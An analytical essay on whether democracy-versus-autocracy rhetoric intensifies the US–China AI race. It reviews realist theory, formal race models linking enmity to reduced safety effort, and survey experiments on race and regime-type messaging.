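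In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) argues that a regime's vulnerability to upheaval at home also helps determine whether it will join an ideological enemy against a shared danger. He was writing about military threats, but AI that escaped human control would be a shared danger too. If his argument carries over, the CCP's confidence in its hold on power will affect whether it can work with Washington on AI safety, and American talk of defeating autocracy is unlikely to help.

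Thomas Pepinsky and Jessica Chen Weiss, then both professors at Cornell, argued in "The Clash of Systems?" (2021) that Washington should avoid ideological competition with Beijing. According to The China Project's *Avoiding ideological conflict with Beijing*, which introduces an interview with them, their reason is that Beijing is mostly on the defensive and doesn't seek to export its political system. They think American democracy is in danger, but not from China. A commentary from the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, makes a similar case, suggesting that Chinese elites would like the United States to be a socialist dictatorship mostly because they would then have no American-promoted liberalism to fear. If these writers are right, ideological competition risks convincing a defensive Beijing that its survival is at stake.

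Haas's evidence helps the critics less than it first appears, because the distance he describes is mainly between political systems and would remain even if every American official spoke politely. According to the same East-West Center commentary, CCP elites learn from their Marxist upbringing to see America as an imperialist power determined to stifle socialist states. That belief did not come from American speeches, though they may confirm it.

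Jervis's later essay raises a bigger difficulty. He calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would settle for security but something other than mistrust prevents them from having it. He concludes that the root of the Cold War was at best a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders expected communism to spread and thought it their duty to help, so a promise to keep the status quo would not have satisfied them. Jervis sees little reason to think that even the best diplomacy could have ended the conflict before Mikhail Gorbachev stopped viewing world politics as a class struggle. If the US–China rivalry is like that, gentler language won't end it. But the comparison holds only if China wants to spread its system as the Soviet Union did, which Pepinsky and Weiss deny.

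### The structural reply

Structural realists trace rivalry to the absence of any authority above states, rather than to ideology. Kenneth Waltz, who founded the school in the 1970s, argued that each state must therefore protect itself, and none can be sure what the others intend now or will intend in ten years. So states respond to one another's power, whatever their constitutions, and the strongest ones compete. John Mearsheimer drew a harsher conclusion from similar premises. He argued that because no state knows how much power is enough, a great power is safest when it dominates its own region and keeps any rival from dominating another. On either account, two countries as large as America and China would compete over a technology as important as AI even if both were democracies.

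It also follows that governments should discount speeches, since a government planning an attack would promise peace just as a peaceful one would. Sensible planners prepare for what the other side could do with its missiles, chips and data centres. A Chinese planner could learn a good deal about American policy from the chip controls alone, without hearing a speech about freedom.

History offers this argument plenty of support. Elbridge Colby and Robert Kaplan (2020) point out in *The Ideology Delusion* that governments of every kind have tried to dominate their regions, including Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the United States in nineteenth-century North America. They say China's size alone would alarm Washington "even if the country were a democracy". They also note that Russia gave up communism and may now oppose the West more strongly than the Soviet Union did in the 1980s. Bellin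 (2025), in *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War*, points to the anxieties between rising and ruling powers, and thinks the First World War should discourage anyone from reducing US–China tension to ideology.

*Stabilizing US China Rivalry*, a study that asked pairs of American and Chinese scholars how to calm the relationship, starts from the view that the rivalry "is not the product of misunderstanding or misperceptions". It blames conflicting interests, deep mistrust, and a perception on each side that the other wants to undermine its power. The conflicts of interest might be the same whatever anyone said, but hostile language could feed mistrust and beliefs about the other side's goals, so the study concedes more to the critics than it seems to. Layne (2020), in *How America Can Stop Its Rivalry With China From Spinning Into War*, makes a similar concession. He calls the two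 governments' quarrel over who was to blame for the coronavirus pandemic a symptom of their rivalry, but he names America's liberal ideology, along with geopolitics, as one of the forces shaping it.

Power can't be the whole explanation, because states fear some powerful countries more than others. Jervis notes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. Today, Britain and Japan are further behind America in AI than China is, yet neither treats the American lead as a threat to its survival. A structural realist can fairly answer that allies under American protection are a special case, but only by accepting that expectations about how a country will use its power also matter.

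Structural theory has trouble explaining even the Cold War, which seems to suit it so well. Many political scientists thought that two superpowers, each able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, should have felt fairly secure. Jervis writes that this theory "never convinced the superpowers' leaders". American officials feared that a defeat anywhere would encourage enemies and dishearten allies, so they made enormous efforts over countries of little intrinsic value, above all Vietnam. Their beliefs led them into more conflict than the balance of power required.

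The advice to ignore words and watch capabilities is also harder to follow with AI, since nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a leader who feared that a rival was about to use it that way might attack first. When an American executive says that AI will give democracies lasting dominance, Chinese leaders may doubt it, but they have no easy way to check.

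### Realists who object to the language

People who believe the rivalry is about power can still reject the democracy-versus-autocracy framing. Colby and Kaplan want a hard line on China but think ideological language does harm. They argue that treating the contest as mainly ideological turns it into an "existential cage match" in which America must try to transform the Chinese state, giving Beijing more reason to take catastrophic risks to avoid defeat. They also expect the framing to drive away partners, since Vietnam isn't a democracy and no country in Southeast Asia is likely to qualify as a model one.

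They would rather tell Beijing that America "can live with a China governed by the CCP", provided it respects the interests of America and its allies. They see a model in Richard Nixon, who negotiated with Mao Zedong during the Cultural Revolution. They warn against the attitude of John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state who refused to shake the Chinese premier's hand in 1954, because they believe such attitudes contributed to America missing its chance to exploit the split between China and the Soviet Union.

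This offer might not reassure Beijing much. Colby and Kaplan still want a coalition to stop China from dominating Asia, and some Chinese leaders may see little difference between an enemy of their party and an enemy of their country's rise. But a dispute about trade or territory could at least be settled. Applied to AI, their advice would end the talk about regimes but not the race, so it would satisfy only some of the critics.

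Other hawks think the advice is impractical. Brands and Cooper (2021) argue in *U.S.-Chinese Rivalry Is a Battle Over Values* that competing ideals and systems of government drive the rivalry as much as competing interests do. They wrote in Foreign Affairs that removing ideology from American policy would be "both ahistorical and unstrategic". They also deny that America must give up diplomatic flexibility to focus on ideology. Levine argues in *Ideological Competition With China Is Inevitable* that the two countries will compete over ideology whether or not anyone wants them to.

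The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Colby and Kaplan accept that Beijing thinks in substantially ideological terms and that standing up for freedom attracts allies. They object to presenting the whole rivalry as a fight between systems, not to American criticism of repression. Anthropic and OpenAI present the rivalry that way when they say that democratic AI must prevail.

### Does China want security or expansion?

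The harm hostile language does depends largely on what China wants. Glaser distinguishes states that seek only security from "greedy" states, which would try to expand even if they felt safe. If China mainly wants security, telling it that democracies must defeat autocracies adds to the fear that makes it compete. A greedy China would compete anyway, so the same language would do little harm and might help by rallying America's allies.

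Americans have put more effort into measuring China's strength than into working out its aims. Scobell and He (2026) describe one group of experts who warn against underestimating China, another who think people overhype the threat, and a third who want to "right size" it. They write that all three groups share "an obsession with Chinese capabilities".

Better evidence about China's aims might still not settle whether it is a greedy state or a defensive one. Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to pressure the West over Berlin, which looks greedy. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, which looks defensive. Jervis concludes from this case that the answer can depend on how far back one traces a state's reasons.

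Jervis also warns that some governments are too insecure for anyone to reassure, so conciliating them is as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor, even though their motives are defensive. Some rulers also need enemies, as Stalin did to justify repression at home, so a friendlier America would have been a problem for him.

The framing therefore does the most harm if China wants security and is still open to reassurance. Rendall and colleagues think AI may be a case like this. They see no clear sign that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

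### How much can a speech reveal?

The following example is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose that Beijing gives a 30 per cent chance to the view that Washington wants regime change in China. An American leader then gives a speech about defeating autocracy. Suppose also that American leaders would use such hostile rhetoric 90 per cent of the time if they wanted regime change and 50 per cent of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, Beijing's estimate should become

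(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.27 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 44 per cent

Now suppose Chinese analysts know that American politicians talk this way to please voters. They think hostile rhetoric is 80 per cent likely even from leaders who have no interest in regime change. The same speech then raises the estimate much less:

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33 per cent

Structural realists are describing the second result when they say that rivals discount speeches, and Beijing has good reasons to discount American ones. Jervis reports that some historians think Harry Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet threat to win over the public. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying over China to earlier cases in which groups that had inside knowledge and stood to gain from competition inflated a foreign threat. A Chinese analyst could reasonably treat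 an AI company's warning about autocracy as partly a sales pitch.

But if hostile talk is routine, its absence is more informative. With the second set of numbers, an American leader who pointedly avoided the subject would lower Beijing's estimate from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent, whereas a hostile speech raised it by only three points. This assumes that Beijing takes the mild language as sincere, but suspicious governments often see such language as a trick.

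Policies are usually better evidence of a government's intentions than speeches because governments give up more to carry them out. But a Chinese analyst can't tell from chip controls whether America wants regime change, because Washington would want to slow down Chinese AI whether it hoped to topple the CCP or only to remain the stronger power. Statements about regimes address that question directly. Words may therefore affect Beijing's view of what America ultimately wants more than its view of how much harm America can do.

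Speeches can also constrain the people who give them. In the argument about Truman that Jervis reports, once the public was alarmed, leaders knew they would suffer politically if they tried to reduce tensions, whether or not anyone in Moscow had listened. American politicians who condemn autocracy to win votes may have little effect on Beijing, but the same voters could later punish a president for signing an AI agreement with an autocracy. So far, that risk hasn't prevented the US–China summits of 2026.

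### Creating a rivalry and intensifying one

Structural realists have a strong case that America and China would be rivals however people described them, but a weaker one about how dangerous the rivalry has to be. For most of the Cold War, the same two superpowers held the same opposed ideologies, yet tension rose and fell, and they signed arms agreements. Jervis thinks the outlines of a European settlement acceptable to both were visible by the early 1950s. They took almost a quarter of a century to formalise it, and he believes they might have done so sooner, and with less strife, if each had understood the other's fears, though he doubts that diplomacy could have ended the Cold War itself.

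Critics of the framing can therefore concede that it didn't create the rivalry and barely weaken their case. Their main fears are that companies will cut safety margins, talks will fail, and a frightened government will strike first. These dangers all depend on how intense the rivalry is, and language could affect that even if power and interest started it. Lin and Ralston (2026) worry that talk of an American consensus on China encourages a false certainty that the rivalry is "inevitable and unlimited in scope", but an inevitable rivalry could easily still have limits.

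Nobody can work out the size of the effect from theory, because it depends on how often an American president with no interest in regime change would talk about defeating autocracy, and on how much faster China would build AI if its estimate were 44 per cent instead of 30.

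## Formal models: how hostility toward a rival changes safety effort

Some researchers have tried to get further with mathematics. They build models of AI races in which hostility is a number, then change that number, leave the rest alone, and see what happens to safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that later ones start from. It works like this:

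1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions cost speed.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

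The last number, *e*, is enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose a team must choose between certain defeat by a rival with safe AI and certain victory with AI that might cause a disaster. It will choose victory as long as the chance of disaster is below *e*. A team with an enmity of 0.1 would accept up to a one-in-ten chance of disaster to avoid losing.

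### The equilibrium, step by step

In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to real life, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so solving the model means finding one safety level that no team would want to leave.

Suppose every team has chosen *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

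- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

The team has no reason to move when the gain equals the cost:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

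Safety can't exceed 1, so the full answer is *s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*)), which is the formula in the paper.

With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives complete safety, while an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster.

Suppose both teams start at complete safety and one cuts its safety level to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59.5 per cent. If enmity is 1, its expected payoff rises from 0.50 to about 0.54, so the cut is worth making. If enmity is 0.5, its expected payoff falls from 0.75 to about 0.74. When enmity is 1, the teams keep undercutting each other until both are at 0.5. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what it would have had if neither had cut safety.

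In this version, enmity has no effect on the risk of disaster until it exceeds μ/*n*. With two teams, raising enmity from 0 to 0.5 leaves the risk unchanged, but at 0.75 the risk is one in three. The formula depends on *n* multiplied by *e*, so doubling the number of teams has the same effect as doubling enmity. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 produces a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

### Why knowing more can be worse

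Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 39% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 10% | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own strength or its rivals' can only guess whether cutting safety would change the result. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is just ahead, it can see that cutting safety might win the race.

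When each of two teams knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is enmity, as long as that level is below 1. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions, and disaster is most likely when both teams are weak. Even as enmity approaches zero, the risk of disaster falls only to about one in three, because a team that took more care would often lose to a weaker team taking even less.

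When everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the leader's margin, Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety at least Δ lower, which gives it a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The runner-up therefore stays back as long as *se* is no more than Δ, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2, but can reach a safety level of only 0.5 if enmity is 0.4.

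This formula is a simple version of the argument for a healthy lead. A bigger lead does allow more safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but doubling enmity reduces safety as much as halving the lead does. The enmity in the formula is the runner-up's, so if America is ahead, it will be less cautious the more Chinese leaders would mind an American victory. Telling them that it would mean another 1991 presumably increases their enmity. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits should reduce it, if Beijing believes the offer.

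The finding about information doesn't count against verification in general, because the dangerous information in the model is about who is ahead, and an inspector could check precautions without publishing that. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### Where words could enter the model

If American talk about autocracy persuades people that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, it raises enmity (*e*), and in the model safety then falls or stays the same. This result supports critics of the framing, but the model doesn't show that talk raises enmity, because enmity is an input. Supporters of the framing can still say that their speeches only describe the stakes.

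Race framing that doesn't mention political systems would affect safety effort through parameters other than hostility. The claim that China is only months behind, for example, is about Δ, and a leader that believes it will cut safety effort even if nobody's hostility has changed.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but American speeches would probably affect Americans first. The paper doesn't cover unequal enmity, but its method can. Suppose there are again two teams, with μ = 1 and no information about capability, and one team's enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 while the other's stays at 0.5. The more hostile team lowers its safety from 1 to about 0.68. The other team lowers its own from 1 to about 0.78, because it now has more reason to stop a careless rival from winning. The chance of disaster rises from zero to about 28 per cent.

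This would only require China to notice that American companies were taking more risks. The effect of the framing would then be hard to find in Chinese sources, because Chinese officials would be complaining about American behaviour rather than American rhetoric.

### "Better dead than Red"

During the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red", meaning that nuclear war would be preferable to communist rule. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the slogan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they warn about officials who would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because the choice seemed to be "risk omnicide or lose". They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

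An official doesn't need to believe the slogan to behave this way. Accepting a 10 per cent risk of disaster to avoid certain defeat requires an enmity of only 0.1, which means seeing defeat as a tenth as bad as disaster. Applying Compton's limit to the same choice would give an enmity of 0.000003. Most of the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe therefore comes from people who agree that a disaster would be much worse than losing.

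Someone who takes the slogan literally has an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but do not analyze it. Their derivation for teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' still works above 1, and the results do not change abruptly at that point. With two such teams and an enmity of 2, the safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent.

When enmity is below 1, a team benefits from its rival's precautions, but when enmity is above 1, it would rather its rival's AI failed, even though the failure would be a disaster for everyone. It would then keep quiet about any dangerous flaw it found in the rival's system and have no interest in the joint safety research that Rendall and colleagues recommend.

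If enmity is above 2, two evenly matched teams would both prefer certain disaster to a fair race with perfect safety, because they would find an even chance of losing too awful. No safety agreement could therefore attract them.

Few people would say this about human extinction, but enmity also depends on what they think a disaster would involve. An official who expects a loss of control to cause some expensive accidents and a bad year for the industry could easily consider a Chinese victory worse, without being a fanatic. Doubts about AI risk can therefore raise enmity, as hatred of a rival can.

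### Races that need no hatred

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, presents a model that does not include enmity. Two countries each either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to get AGI first. The first country receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

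Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. This leaves two possibilities:

- If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate although they would be better off if neither did.
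- If it is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, and each country's choice depends on what it expects from the other.

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 4, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which is less than *c*, so restraint can last. If the prize for coming first rises to 13, the gain becomes 2.7 and restraint collapses, even though no one's feelings about the rival have changed. Hostility can enter the model by making second place worse. If coming second to this particular rival would be so miserable that *B* falls from 4 to 1, the gain also rises to 2.7 and restraint collapses.

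The model may make racing look better than it is, because it assumes the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, holding back does nothing for safety once a rival has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one. In another version of their model, where the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if ordinary AI yields greater benefits at the baseline pace.

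*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a race that arises from a concern with power alone. It assumes that countries value being ahead of each other more than they value safety, and finds that each then cuts its alignment work to the minimum. A structural realist would expect much the same of two great powers, whatever their political systems.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms may pace themselves, which means that the leader races to a chosen distance past the safe point, then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. Pacing is more likely if safety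 research is fast, the danger is high, and the firms care more about future profits. But under some conditions the only stable outcome is for both firms to race forever, and this can happen even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

So two companies can race recklessly even without hostility toward each other, and removing every reference to China from their lobbying would not remove the pressure to do so.

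### The desperate runner-up

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe combine enmity with a race that unfolds over time. In each round, two states decide whether to use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides, which is Armstrong's scale with 1 subtracted from each payoff. More enmity never makes a disaster less likely in their model, though sometimes it makes no difference.

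The effect of a lead depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer than a close race. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk even while behind, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. The risk then falls if it catches up, since it can compete without being so reckless.

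The entente strategy aims for a lead so large that China stops competing. If Stafford and colleagues are right, the most dangerous period comes before that, when China is behind but still close enough to be tempted to gamble on safety. More hostility between the two countries would strengthen that temptation. This is a problem for people who want both a lead of a year or two and a public campaign against China's political system.

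### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a selfish country would stop racing to superintelligence. In their model, each of two countries either races, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. Pausing slows a country down but doesn't take it out of the contest, so if both pause, one of them still wins with a safe system.

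A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* reflects military power, spillover benefits for the loser, and hostility between the two. Losing control of AI harms everyone by an amount *C*, which can be larger than 1. The other two inputs are the gap in capability and how uncertain the result of the race is.

For two equal countries with *W* at 1 and fairly low uncertainty, the formulas give three outcomes:

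- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the result also helps, because it makes a sprint less likely to secure victory. When the countries are far apart, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the trailing country races to overtake it.

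This result supports the case for a moratorium, because an agreement can be in both countries' interest even if each is selfish and the winner gets everything, provided that each is afraid enough of losing control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding the accumulating risk of catastrophe to a race can create conditions for cooperation.

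Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they think fear of losing control is growing. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, a summit, new safety institutes and an executive order by President Biden, which Trump has since revoked. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024. It shows that many people are worried, but it is little evidence of whether the leaders who would have to sign an agreement now fear disaster more than defeat.

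### Does enmity or the prize matter more?

In several of these models, the two are hard to separate. If the payoffs in the moratorium paper are put on Armstrong's scale, where winning is 1 and disaster is 0, then *W* and *C* combine into a single number:

*e* = *W*/(1 + *C*)

For equal countries at the lower level of uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable when this number is below about 0.39, and each country pauses whatever the other does when it is below about 0.10. A high number has the same effect whether it comes from leaders hating their rival, expecting the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or not taking losing control seriously. Evidence that enmity in this sense makes races dangerous therefore does not yet show that talk about political systems does. For the same reason, a speech about the danger of losing control could offset a speech about autocracy.

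The answer changes if restraint means that nobody builds the technology. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post of August 2026 on the forum LessWrong, makes this assumption. If both sides refrain, there is no winner and so no loser. Each side is tempted to break a pause only by the prize, which it has to weigh against the chance of doom. Mutual restraint is stable when the chance of doom is above

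prize ÷ (prize + harm from doom)

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, so on these assumptions hostile language cannot turn a stable pause into a prisoner's dilemma just by making defeat sound worse.

But the language could still prevent the pause from starting, because a country that pauses while its rival builds loses the race, and the worse losing seems, the more each country must trust the other before it pauses. Suppose that the prize is worth 1, doom costs 9, and the chance of doom is 20 per cent, which makes the danger great enough, relative to the prize, for a pause to hold. If hostility raises the cost of losing from 1 to 5, the confidence each country needs that the other will pause rises from 44 per cent to 71 per cent. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma of this kind.

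The effect of hostility also depends heavily on how much speed a developer gains by skimping on safety. In Armstrong's model, μ sets how much skill counts relative to skimping. When there are two teams and neither knows its own or the other's capability, raising μ from 1 to 2 leads both to choose complete safety, even at an enmity of 1. If a few more weeks of testing would rarely make a country lose the race, hostile language will do little to reduce its testing.

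The other is whether the racers choose their safety effort at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), AI becomes safer over time at a fixed rate, which is the same for both countries. In a model like that, hostility could make a country launch sooner but couldn't reduce its spending on safety research. Real companies and governments choose both when to launch and how much to spend on safety, and those choosing include engineers and executives who may think about China very differently from the president.

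## Experiments: how people respond to race and regime-type messages

In the formal models, the modeller chooses the level of hostility. Experiments can test whether a speech or a news story changes it. Researchers randomly assign people to groups that see different messages, then compare what the groups say or do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the message.

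### Three messages about an arms race

The best-known experiment on AI race messages dates from June 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. Their institute, the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, published the results as GovAI (2019).

Everyone first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the US and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other groups, of about 500 people, read one further message:

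- **National advantage:** Some military and technology leaders want America to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a national security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **Risk of war:** The race may lead both countries to deploy military AI that they can't fully understand or control. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the most likely cause of a third world war.
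- **Common humanity:** This message had the same warning about military AI, but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also create it for the good of the world.

All the groups then judged two statements. One said that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other said that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

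| Message | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| National advantage | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The message about national advantage did not make people more eager to invest in military AI. It may have made them slightly less willing to cooperate, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Only the war message had a clear effect. In GovAI's chapter on these results, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27 per cent. The effect is smaller than it sounds, because the average score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage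 points.

Even this result is shaky. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about uncontrolled military AI but had no such effect. Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons, testing three messages against the control group on two statements. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 per cent level would still be about one in four.

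The control group in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared versions of race framing and had no group without it. This makes it weaker evidence about the effect of race framing than it seems. None of the messages mentioned democracy or autocracy.

### Few newer tests

Few researchers have since randomised a message about China and measured support for AI regulation, a slowdown or a treaty. One of the closest recent attempts is the LessWrong post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. Some participants read a US-China conflict scenario in which their national security team unanimously recommended an immediate military strike to remove a plausible existential threat. Of these participants, 38 per cent said they would authorise the strike.

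Participants also estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation over the next 100 years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four:

- an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons: 48 per cent, against 39 in the control group
- mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres: 28 per cent, against 23
- a robust mutual pause in AI development: 19 per cent, against 13
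- moving most AI research into a jointly monitored international project: 20 per cent, against 13

A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, so differences at least this large would appear about four times in a hundred if the scenario had no effect. This is weak evidence, and it concerns what people expect, not what they want. Still, it is the opposite of what we would expect from the critics' third link. Perhaps a vivid picture of war makes an agreement seem more necessary, and therefore more likely.

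A better test would be easy to run. Three groups would read about a proposed AI safety rule. The second group would also read that China is close behind, and the third that an autocracy is close behind and would use AI to end freedom. Comparing support for the rule in the first two groups would show the effect of race framing. Comparing the second and third would show what talk about political systems adds, which is evidence that critics of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing badly need.

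### How players react to a rival's risks

Hostile words may matter less than a rival's visible actions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants for a simple race. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or choose Unsafe to advance one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

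The data did not support the two researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, or that general attitudes to risk would help explain players' choices. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it disappeared, or even reversed, for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

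Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. But the patterns fit the earlier point that China would only have to notice American companies taking more risks, because neither player was told anything about the other's political system.

### Does it matter that the rival is an autocracy?

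Political scientists have tested the effect of regime type more thoroughly, but with nuclear weapons rather than AI. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in the US and Britain about a country on the brink of developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, and all then said whether they would support a military strike against it. In both the US and Britain, support was more than ten percentage points lower when the target was a democracy.

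The weapons programme was the same in both versions, so power alone can't explain the difference. This is evidence against the view that regime type is only a label people attach to rivals they already fear, at least among the public.

Tomz and Weeks also asked why regime type mattered. People thought a democracy with nuclear weapons would be less of a threat and that attacking one would be more immoral. These two beliefs accounted for most of the effect, while expectations about the cost of a strike or its chance of success explained little. The division between threat and morality is less certain than the overall effect because it comes from follow-up questions about beliefs, which can't be randomly assigned.

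Someone who thinks an autocracy's AI is more threatening would have a reason to accept thinner safety margins to beat it. Thinking only that attacking an autocracy is less wrong would not give them that reason, but it might make them quicker to approve sabotage or a strike on a data centre. The moral belief therefore matters mainly for the argument about war, while the belief about threat matters for both war and loss of control.

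Other researchers have asked whether respondents were really reacting to democracy. Brian Rathbun, Christopher Sebastian Parker and Caleb Pomeroy argued in 2025 that Americans hear "democracy" and picture a mostly white country, which they are then reluctant to attack. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, answer by splitting the effect in two:

total effect = *αβ* + *γ*

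Here *α* is how much the word "democracy" makes people think a country is white, *β* is how much that belief changes their support for war, and *γ* is how much the word changes their support in all other ways. If either *α* or *β* is zero, race explains none of the effect.

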